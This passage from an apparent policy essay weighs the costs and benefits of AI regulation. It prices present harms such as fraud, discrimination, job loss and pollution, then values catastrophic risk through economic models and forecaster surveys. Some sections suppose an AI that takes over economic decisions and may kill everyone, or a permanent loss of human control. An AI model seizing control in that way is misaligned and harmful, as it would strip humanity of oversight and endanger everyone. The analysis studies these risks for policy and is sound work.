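Neither side in the later argument paid much attention to this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* maintained that the costs still outweighed the benefits. It cited a direct cost of $1.2 billion and noted that federal law classes a rule as major at $100 million a year, but that threshold only identifies large rules, whether or not their benefits exceed their costs. In its replies to comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency relied on the cybercrime total to argue that the benefits greatly outweighed the costs.

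### The European Union's assessment

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights but did not give them a monetary total.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft of that assessment. It accepted a revised version in March 2021 but still wanted the Commission to explain more clearly how it had calculated the costs and why they differed from those in the study it had commissioned. These doubts were about costs, which are normally easier to estimate than benefits. Later that year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the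 commissioned study replied that the estimate applied costs meant for high-risk systems far too widely.

An official could not calculate a net benefit from the European assessment and would have to judge whether better protection of rights was worth the cost. California's assessment gives a net benefit of $277 billion, but an official could learn almost nothing about automated decisions from that figure.

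### Fraud, discrimination, job loss and pollution

Fraud has some of the best data of any present harm from AI. The FBI put losses from AI-aided fraud at $893 million in 2025. California's fivefold adjustment would raise that to about $4.5 billion, compared with the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $6.3 billion.

None of these figures measures how much harm AI adds. A swindler who clones a grandson's voice might have got the same money with an ordinary phone call. The figure an analyst needs depends on the policy being evaluated. A fraud unit that blocks such calls prevents the whole loss, while a restriction on voice-cloning software prevents only the part that criminals could not have stolen by other means.

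Fraud is also easy to count twice. *Advancing Accurate and Objective Cybercrime Metrics* (2020) quotes a 2003 paper by Ryan and Jefferson, who found that many security surveys questioned several people from the same organisation, so a survey could count one virus many times. Similarly, if a bank refunds a customer, both may report the loss. And if the fraud unit and California's cybersecurity audits both claim credit for preventing the same theft, adding their benefits counts the theft twice.

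There is no accepted national estimate, in dollars, of the harm from discriminatory AI decisions. Settlements provide a few figures. In July 2025, for example, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that its automated lending model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. But the size of a settlement depends on the strength of the evidence and the cost of going to trial as well as the harm.

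Analysts can price part of the harm. Someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects may lose months of pay, but the employer usually hires somebody else, whose gain offsets much of that loss when the two are added together. The remaining cost comes from putting a less suitable person in the job, and it may be small even when the injustice is serious. Analysts could try to price the injustice itself by asking what people would pay to avoid it. But poor people would offer less because they have less, and asking them to pay implies that they must buy equal treatment, which the law already entitles them to. Asking how much compensation they would accept avoids that assumption, but some people will refuse any sum, and a single refusal makes the average meaningless.

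A better course is to put no price on the right and to report, next to the monetary total, how many wrongful refusals a measure would prevent. Officials can then see what the measure achieves for its cost. California's assessment gives no such number, so readers cannot tell how many cases of discrimination the $448 million would prevent.

Job losses have been counted, but it is unclear what the counts measure. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that US employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 of the job cuts they announced in 2025. That figure could be too high, since some employers may have blamed AI rather than admit that business was poor. But it also leaves out people whom companies didn't hire because of AI, so it could instead be much too low.

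Even an accurate count would not settle the cost, which depends partly on whether displaced workers find new jobs. Suppose a company replaces a worker who earns $80,000 a year with software that costs $20,000 a year. The company saves $60,000 a year, and the worker loses $80,000 a year until they find another job. If they soon find one producing something of similar value, total output rises and there is a net gain. If they stay unemployed, the net loss is about $20,000 a year, before counting any damage to health or family life. Adding the lost income tax would count it twice, because it is already part of the $80,000.

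Pollution from data centres fits cost-benefit analysis much better. Power stations and backup generators emit fine particles and gases that damage people's lungs and hearts, and nobody gains from the damage. In *The Unpaid Toll* (first released in 2024), Han, Wu and colleagues estimated that US data centres could cause about 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030, and a total health cost of more than $20 billion. Those deaths alone would come to $18.5 billion at the Department of Transportation's 2025 value of a statistical life ($14.2 million), so most of the total depends on that value.

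The estimate covers everything data centres do, including streaming films and storing company records, so only part of it is due to AI. If AI accounted for a third of data centres' electricity use, its share would be roughly $7 billion a year. The estimate is also a forecast for 2030, and it would change if operators moved to cleaner power or built faster than expected.

An agency cannot simply add up these four harms. The fraud figure is an amount of stolen money, the job figure is a number of announcements, the pollution figure is a projection, and discrimination has no figure. If the agency ranked the harms by dollar total, it would put pollution first and discrimination last, mostly because health economists have spent decades pricing air pollution.

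### Counting losses by who bears them

Distributional weights can change which measure ranks first. The weight on a small loss is (m ÷ y)^η, where m is the median income, y is the income of the person who bears the loss, and η is relative risk aversion. When η is zero, a dollar lost counts the same for everyone.

| Person's income | Weight if η = 1 | Weight if η = 1.4 | Weight if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
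| A quarter of the median | 4 | 7.0 | 16 |
| Half the median | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| The median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Suppose one measure would protect $10 million belonging to people on half the median income, and another would protect $20 million belonging to people on twice the median. An unweighted sum favours the second measure. If the analyst gives poorer people's dollars more weight and sets η at 1.4, as US guidance did from 2023 until early 2025, the $10 million counts as about $26 million and the $20 million as less than $8 million, which favours the first measure. The same is true for any η above 0.5, so in this case the analyst doesn't need to know the exact value.

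Weights also stop transfers from cancelling out. If automation moves $1,000 from a worker on half the median income to a shareholder on twice the median, the unweighted sum is zero. With η at 1.4, the worker's loss counts as $2,640 and the shareholder's gain as $380, for a net loss of $2,260.

This simple form of the formula understates large losses, because each further dollar lost hurts more as a person gets poorer. For someone on the median income who loses half a year's pay and has no savings, an η of 1.4 makes the loss count as about 1.6 times its dollar amount, even though the first dollar lost has a weight of 1. This matters for fraud and job loss, which cost some people nearly everything.

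A weight based on income alone can be too high for a retired person with a low income but large savings. Analysts also have to weight costs, since businesses may pass the expense of audits on to poor customers. They should not apply the weights to deaths already priced at a single national value of a statistical life. That value treats a poor person's death as equal to a rich person's, so adding a weight of 2.6 would make the poor person's death count for more than twice as much.

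What the weights cannot do is supply a missing price. Discrimination that enters the sum at zero remains zero whatever η is.

### The case for putting present harms first

Many critics of AI companies think governments should deal with present harms before possible catastrophes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues took this position in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that talk of hypothetical risks drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

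The best argument for this order starts from the evidence that present harms produce. Fraud victims file complaints, and rejected applicants can sue. An agency that funds a fraud unit can find out within a year or two whether losses fell, then expand the unit or close it. Officials trying to prevent a catastrophe don't get this feedback, because the catastrophe probably won't happen in any given year whatever they do.

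Fairness also matters, because the people whom a faulty screening system turns away often gain little from AI, while the company that uses it saves money. Those people cannot easily insure themselves or move to a competitor, especially if several employers buy the same software. Many of these harms have known remedies, such as a refund or an appeal to a person with the power to change the decision. California's final rules exempt some businesses from offering an opt-out if they provide such an appeal. If a government can repair a harm cheaply now and chooses not to, the delay is hard to justify by citing a disaster that may never happen.

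The reply is that being measurable does not make a harm larger. For one set of California rules, the entire priced benefit came from reducing cybercrime, which the FBI counts. Reducing discrimination added nothing to the total because nobody had suitable data, but it would be absurd to conclude that discrimination did no damage. Anyone who objects to counting discrimination as zero can't consistently count catastrophes as zero just because their probability is hard to estimate.

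If a harm can be corrected, action now is likely to work, which raises the value of acting. But if a refund would be just as good next year, waiting does less damage than it would for a loss that nobody can reverse, which weakens the case for acting now. The argument from correctability is strongest for harms that can be corrected only for a short time, such as a wrongful refusal of housing, where an appeal is of little use once the family has had to leave the city.

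Unequal burdens deserve extra weight, and distributional weights based on income provide some of it. Giving present harms priority as well would count the same inequality twice, unless the reason is an injustice that those weights miss. A catastrophe could also fall hardest on poor people, who have the fewest means of protecting themselves.

The argument from evidence holds up best, but it concerns measures more than harms. It gives an agency good reason to trust the estimated benefit of the fraud unit more than that of the safety tests. It does not show that the fraud unit's benefit is larger, and the agency still needs some figure for the damage a catastrophe would do before it can compare the two.

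## Putting a price on a catastrophe

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a US federal judge and law professor, put the price of human extinction at $600 trillion. Posner doubled the world population of 6 billion to allow for future people who would never be born, then multiplied by $50,000 a life. He was mainly concerned with asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and accidents in physics laboratories, and thought that machines able to attack or enslave people were still decades away.

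*The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, explains how Posner used this figure. Spending on the asteroid threat was about $4 million a year. Dividing that by $600 trillion gives roughly 1 in 150 million, the yearly probability at which the expected loss would equal the spending. An asteroid large enough to kill nearly everyone arrives about once every 50 to 100 million years, so by this test the spending was a little low but of the right order of magnitude.

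Posner called the method "inverse cost-benefit analysis". It resembles break-even analysis, but it compares spending with the whole risk when it should compare spending with the reduction in risk. Parson shows how to correct this. If raising spending by 1% lowers the probability of disaster by a%, the best amount to spend is a × P × L, where P is the remaining probability and L is the loss. Posner's rule leaves out a, so it is right only when a equals one.

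The $50,000 is also peculiar because it comes from a rule that can put a lower price on a worse disaster. Posner accepted the usual value of a few million dollars a life for ordinary risks, but cut it a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, arguing that people tend to ignore them. A smaller asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would be more likely, so Posner priced those deaths at $2 million each, for a total of $3,000 trillion, five times the price of extinction. For a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans, Posner used $7 million a life and, as the magazine Reason reported from a talk, added $300 trillion for pain and suffering.

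Parson finds none of the reasons for the hundredfold cut persuasive. Economists have few studies of such tiny risks, but that isn't evidence that people value their lives less when facing them. People also overestimate some small risks, especially unfamiliar or dreaded ones. The cut did make Posner's case for spending more on asteroids cautious, since an ordinary value of life would have strengthened it.

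### The particle accelerator

Posner's best-known example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State that started operating in 2000. A few people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same and shrink the Earth to a ball about 100 metres across.

Posner assumed the collider's research was worth $250 million a year for ten years. At a 3% discount rate, that came to $400 million more than the collider's cost of $1.7 billion. He put the chance of destroying the Earth at 1 in 10 million a year. Multiplying that chance by a loss of $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years after discounting. Including this expected loss turned the collider's net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

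Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. Hemel's Harvard Crimson article, *The End of the World As We Know It?*, gives 1 in 10 million as the chance of catastrophe over the whole decade. The expected loss would then be only about $50 million and the collider would pass the cost-benefit test, although Posner's total matches a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million. Parson points out that a risk assessment from CERN, the European physics laboratory, put the upper limit at 1 in 500 million a year, which reduces the expected loss to $10 million. But using an ordinary value of life would multiply that loss by 40 to 100, again canceling most or all of the net benefit. And if the research was worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider would barely cover its costs even with no risk at all.

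The probability was the weakest input. Harvard physicists told Hemel that the risk was effectively zero, partly because very-high-energy cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Because every input is so uncertain, Parson doubts that such a calculation would ever settle the matter, and expects people to decide by how they weigh prudence against the pursuit of knowledge.

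### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a global catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade and use ordinary values of life. They start from a list of measures to reduce that risk, which they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion in total over ten years and to lower the probability of a catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points. That saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and receives all the benefit at the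 end. Ten years of discounting at 7% roughly halves the benefit to $646 billion, which is still 1.6 times the cost.

Most of these choices make the package look less worthwhile. With a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which the authors think more realistic, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. The package does less well if we price years of healthy life, as health economists do. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion, only just above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that US medical researchers often cite, the benefit would be about $206 billion, less than the cost unless the package lowered the risk by nearly 0.2 points.

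The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. A break-even figure should be expressed as a share of the existing risk, and the package has to remove a little over 3% of that risk to cover its cost. That seems modest for $400 billion of spending, but nobody has measured whether the package would achieve it.

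The package covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Its itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures may be worth funding even without counting the risk of a global catastrophe. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures' annual cost.

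An official could therefore accept the case for the package and learn little from it about AI. At the same prices, the $10 billion for AI breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley's source for the AI risk puts it at 10% over a century, or about 1% per decade, so the money would have to remove about 0.15% of the decade's risk. For someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller, even eliminating it would be worth less than $10 billion.

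### Spending as a share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a country should spend to reduce the danger from AI alone. Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Jones admits that nobody can say whether 4% was the right amount, so the comparison only suggests a rough scale for spending on AI risk.

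The argument then turns to a formula for the best amount to spend:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. It plays the same role as the missing a in Posner's rule. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious guess. The risk is a 1% chance of extinction. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption, which is about $56,000 a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so even a country that expects its spending to have little effect should spend nearly 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

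The full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with a curve. In the baseline case, the chance of extinction within ten years is 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This spending is far above the rough estimate of 1.8%, mainly because the curve implies an effectiveness of about 0.28 at that level, nearly 30 times the cautious guess.

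Halving either the risk or the value of a life lowers optimal spending to 8.3% of GDP. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, optimal spending is 5.9%.

Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk varied from 0 to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and exactly zero in 33.1%.

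The zeros come from combinations of low risk and ineffective spending. In this model the first dollar does more good than any later one, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, none is. Jones gives an approximate test, which multiplies three numbers:

- the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline)
- the number of years available (10)
- the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, as a fraction of one year's GDP (0.6)

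Spending is worthwhile whenever the product exceeds 1, and the baseline product is 3. The product would fall to 0.6 if spending were five times less effective or the removable share were five times smaller, and to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. In each of these cases, the country should spend nothing.

How often the best amount to spend is zero therefore depends on the ranges Jones chose. Jones draws the risk evenly between 0 and 2%, so it falls below 0.1% in only one run in twenty. Someone who believes the risk is probably below 0.1% would get zero most of the time. Raising the top of the range to 10% cuts the zeros to 12.8% of runs. The exact zeros also depend on the shape of the curve. If a few cheap early measures would do a lot of good, some spending would nearly always be worthwhile.

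Each run finds the best spending for a country that knows its inputs, but a real government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so the average of 8.1% is not a recommendation. The simulations support a weaker conclusion, that the right amount is probably at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and far above what anyone now spends. Gilson (2026) reports this conclusion from an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, and Jones also reaches it in the version of the paper that later appeared as a book chapter.

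The hardest input to check is how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. If one year's spending lowered the probability by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 33,000 American lives on average, worth $330 billion at $10 million each. That is 300 times the lowest cost but less than a tenth of the highest.

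It is also unclear what counts as spending. Lashkari observes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how AI develops. A rule that delays a dangerous system by a year also delays any medicines or cheap services it would have provided, and those losses should be counted in the rule's cost. In Jones's model, a country can buy safety without changing how AI develops. That assumption fits safety research better than it fits limits on building AI systems.

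### How much risk to accept

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether people should build AI that can do all human work. In their model, this AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. Growth rises from 1.75% a year to as much as 30% or 40%, but the AI may kill everyone as soon as it takes over. They calculate the largest risk of extinction that a planner acting for humanity would accept.

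With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the extinction risk a planner would accept depends almost entirely on relative risk aversion (η), which also sets distributional weights. The planner accepts up to a 45% chance of extinction if η is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. When η is above 1, there is a ceiling on how much good consumption can do, so even unlimited wealth adds only a little to an already comfortable life, while extinction takes away everything. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which is in line with most estimates from people's behaviour.

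The limit also depends on the level of consumption at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. The model sets this at bare subsistence. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, so in a country where the average person consumes $47,000 a year, subsistence would cost $1 a year. With η at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with four or five under Jones's $10 million value of life. If subsistence cost $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 9%. The finding that humanity should accept almost no risk therefore depends heavily on a very high implied value of life.

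Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, even with η at 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because at 30% growth the remaining eighth would exceed today's total consumption in about seven years.

The 87.5% is the most that people would pay for a complete and certain remedy. It isn't comparable with Jones's 15.8%, which is an estimate of how much to spend on partial remedies that get less effective as spending rises. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may be right, but a high willingness to pay supports it only if effective measures exist, and their model doesn't include any.

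### From small risks to large ones

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from what people will pay to avoid small risks, and hardly anyone with a VSL of $10 million could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At that rate, removing a 1% risk would cost $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. As the risk grows, the amount people pay per unit of risk must eventually fall because their money is limited. According to Parson, standard theory implies that the VSL is roughly constant only for risks below about 1 in 1,000.

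The usual reply is that governments pay to reduce risk before a disaster happens, and the reduction for each person can be small even if the disaster would almost certainly kill them. This reply works well for Shulman and Thornley, whose package lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over ten years. That reduction is larger than most of the risks in wage studies, but still within the range where the value of a statistical life should hold.

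Jones considers larger changes and so can't rely on the same defence. The paper's opening argument multiplies $10 million by 1%, but in the full model each further dollar of spending hurts more as people give up more of their income. A simplified formula that ignores this, and also understates how quickly further spending becomes less effective, gives an optimum of 40% of GDP in the baseline case, compared with 15.8% in the full solution.

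Large risks can also push the price up. As Hemel recounts, Posner thought that most people would want a huge sum, perhaps many billions of dollars, to play Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one in six. Someone who had to pay to avoid playing could offer only what they owned. The two sums are close for small risks but very far apart for large ones, so the analyst has to decide whether people should pay to be safe from AI or its developers should pay to expose them to the risk. VSL calculations normally assume the first. The second would favour far stricter limits but would be hard to apply, because some people would refuse any offer.

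### When everyone dies at once

A worker who takes a dangerous job expects the rest of the world to carry on if they die. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) argues that calculations using the value of a statistical life (VSL) require assuming that everyone dying at once costs exactly as much as the same number of people dying separately, and that governments may not act as if this were true.

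Chevalier tests the point on asteroids. The chance that one devastates the United States is about 2.4 in a million a year, and Chevalier guesses that recent work on tracking and deflecting them has halved it. That reduction would save about 4,000 American lives on average over ten years. The programme cost at most $3 billion, so the government paid at most about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest.

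The figure is rough. Much of that 2.4 in a million comes from asteroids that would destroy one city, but the calculation counts the whole US population as dead. Counting only civilisation-ending asteroids raises the price to about $1.2 million per life, while counting benefits beyond the first ten years would lower it. Either way, it remains well below the normal VSL.

But low spending does not necessarily mean that people care less about extinction than about scattered deaths. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of Americans said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought the agency should not do it. People may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Every country also benefits from asteroid defence, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. The asteroid budget is therefore poor evidence of the value of preventing extinction, though it is good evidence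 of what governments will do.

Extinction is arguably worse than the sum of the deaths, because it ends every family and culture and prevents all later generations. Growiec and Prettner add that natural selection should favour more caution about dangers that threaten everyone at once, because a population can replace one person who dies but cannot replace itself. That may explain why people tend to be more cautious about such dangers, but it doesn't show that they are right to be.

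In one respect, the value of a statistical life (VSL) may overstate the loss per person if everyone dies together. When one person dies, relatives grieve and children may lose a parent's income, but after an extinction nobody would be left to suffer those losses. The VSL includes them to the extent that workers ask for higher pay for dangerous jobs because they worry about their families. This could justify lowering the VSL modestly, but not by enough to offset the loss of all future generations for anyone who counts them.

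Parson thinks the most important threshold is the destruction of advanced civilisation, and that it matters less whether the last hungry survivors then die out. AI could also cause disasters that might kill nobody, and Lashkari mentions mass unemployment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of meaningful work. Analysts cannot price any of these with a VSL, but they will underestimate the damage if they leave them out. Growiec and Prettner count permanent loss of control as equivalent to everyone's death, which may overestimate the damage.

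### Foreign and future lives

Shulman and Thornley price only American deaths, although at least 5 billion people would die worldwide. They do this to show that the package passes a cost-benefit analysis even on a selfish view. They think foreign lives matter morally, and point out that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage from carbon emissions.

An analysis that counts foreign deaths must decide how to value each one. VSL estimates are lower in poorer countries because people there have less to spend, and many people find it repugnant to value their lives less for that reason. Distributional weights can offset this difference. If the VSL rises in proportion to income and η is 1, a person with a tenth of another's income has a tenth of the VSL but ten times the weight, so their lives count equally.

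Counting lives worldwide also brings in cheaper ways of saving them. If the $400 billion package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. Some health programmes in poor countries save a life for roughly $5,000. The package would still easily pass a cost-benefit test, but a government that cared equally about everyone might save more lives by spending the money on malaria nets, until everyone at risk was protected.

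Other countries could also share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. Chevalier is less hopeful, because Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence and most countries spend almost nothing. AI is harder still, because if one country slows its AI companies, others may speed theirs up to take the business, and the total risk could rise.

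Posner accounted for future people by doubling the number of deaths. Jones leaves them out of the baseline, then adds one future generation as large as the present population. Each newborn has about twice as much life ahead as a 40-year-old, so this triples the value at stake and raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Adding many more generations could justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive, which is one reason Shulman and Thornley avoid relying on future generations. They calculate that about 80% of the American life-years their package saves belong to people already alive, and that those life-years alone are worth $517 billion, more than the package costs.

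A programme costing 15.8% of GDP, let alone 29.5%, would change what a country can afford to spend on other dangers. The American Economic Association, in a summary of research on averting several disasters, warns against judging such projects one at a time. The $50 million safety tests are small enough to judge on their own. An analyst can therefore replace the earlier assumption of $100 trillion in damage with a price calculated from the number of deaths, and see how much the choice of price matters.

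| Deaths counted in a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people | Damage | Δp at which the $50 million tests break even |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, at the $0.75 million that Chevalier infers from asteroid spending | $140 trillion | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Americans, at $7 million, discounted as in Shulman and Thornley | $650 trillion | 1 in 13 million |
| Americans, at $7 million, without discounting | $1,300 trillion | 1 in 26 million |
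| Everyone, at $7 million, without discounting | $35,000 trillion | 1 in 700 million |

If the tests lower the probability by 1 in 10 million, they are worth about $14 million and $65 million at the two lowest prices, both less than the $89 million that the fraud unit prevents by the FBI's count. At the third price they are worth $130 million, and the choice depends on which estimate of fraud the agency believes. If foreign deaths count as much as American ones, the tests are worth $3.5 billion, more than the fraud unit on either estimate.

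## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

An agency has to multiply the cost it assigns to a catastrophe by its probability. No AI catastrophes are on record, so the published probabilities come from the judgement of researchers and forecasters, and some of them differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Three probabilities that people confuse

People who quote a probability of AI catastrophe usually mean p, the chance that it happens, given what they expect companies and governments to do about it. They might instead mean the chance of catastrophe if a government adopts a particular policy. Cost-benefit analysis needs Δp, the amount by which the policy changes the chance of catastrophe, rather than either of these.

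These numbers can be far apart. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a serious AI accident that frightens the government into paying for the safety tests, and the government won't pay for them otherwise. The risk of catastrophe after an accident is 10% without the tests and 8% with them, and the risk if there is no accident is 2%. Then p is 3.5%. The chance of catastrophe is 8% if the government pays for the tests and 2% if it doesn't, so the tests seem to quadruple the risk, although they lower it from 10% to 8% after an accident. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than other people because they were already ill. An analyst who asks forecasters for the risk with a policy and the risk without it, then subtracts, can get even the sign of Δp wrong.

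Knowing p doesn't help much either. Two experts could both put p at 5% and the chance that the tests go ahead at 80%, but disagree about Δp. One believes the tests wouldn't reduce the risk, so Δp is zero. The other believes the risk is 4.99% with the tests and 5.04% without them, so Δp is 1 in 2,000. If the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, the tests are worth nothing by the first expert's estimate and $50 billion by the second's.

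To estimate Δp, an agency has to compare two definite futures, such as one with its tests and one with only the tests companies already run. It doesn't need to imagine a future with no safety work at all. That matters because a low p can be the result of safety work. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, p would be close to zero, but we would still have reason to prepare. A reader raised this problem in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor. For asteroids, scientists can avoid it by estimating the risk as if nobody did anything. The reader saw no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of making a product that works, and concluded too broadly that probabilities are useless here.

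Still, researchers have put most of their effort into estimating the probability p. Shulman and Thornley had to assume how well their measures would work, and so did Jones.

### Surveys and tournaments

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. It brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and experience in forecasting events such as elections and wars. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, and could earn money for doing so. One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100.

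The table shows what the answers would mean for the safety tests if the tests remove 0.01% of the risk, whatever its size, and extinction would cause $100 trillion in damage.

| Forecast | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected benefit of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | $1.2 billion |
| AI experts, median | 3% | $300 million |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | $25 million |
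| Superforecasters, upper quartile | 1% | $100 million |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | $38 million |

The superforecasters' lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the published graph. At the superforecasters' median, the tests wouldn't cover their $50 million cost. At the experts' median, the tests are worth more than the fraud unit if losses from AI-aided fraud match the FBI's count, but less if they match the Consumer Federation's estimate. The 0.01% figure is invented, and making it ten times larger would raise the benefit by slightly more than switching from the superforecasters' median to the experts'.

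The months of argument changed few minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

The largest survey of AI researchers, according to *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), dates from 2023 and covered 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them said there was at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A known weakness is that researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

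Both sets of answers predate several generations of AI systems, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would say now. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, by September 2026, a number of researchers and company leaders thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. This suggests concern has grown, but it doesn't come from a survey sample and includes no probability. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, declined to give a probability in a public lecture in Toronto later that year.

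Some newer work assesses only how dangerous particular companies' current systems are. For example, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such assessments can draw on tests and records of real incidents, but they cover the systems of one period and do not estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

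### How the question changes the answer

The range from 38% to 51% in the 2023 survey implies that the median answer was below 10% under one wording and at least 10% under another. Researchers asked about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from any future AI advances gave a median probability of 5%. A separate group, asked about the same outcomes only when caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because the first question includes every case covered by the second. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

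Definitions vary as well. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's people but allows recovery, whereas Shulman and Thornley's global catastrophe has to kill at least 5 billion. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. An analyst who takes a probability from one definition and a cost from another will get the wrong expected loss. Suppose someone puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 10%, and half of that is for outcomes in which people survive under permanent oppression. Multiplying the whole 10% by the cost of 5 billion deaths would assign those outcomes a cost that nobody estimated for them.

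The period a probability covers also matters. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year. One year of safety tests might affect only the next year or two of that risk, or it might change how companies build AI for decades. The table above is based on an unstated assumption closer to the second possibility.

People may interpret the same probability differently. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she described her 15% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an estimate would have to be about a thousand times lower to count as techno-optimistic.

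### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of AI catastrophe, but not to such forecasting as an academic activity. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that citing an expert's estimate of 10% isn't enough unless the expert can show where the figure came from. They consider the ways a forecaster might do this and find that none works.

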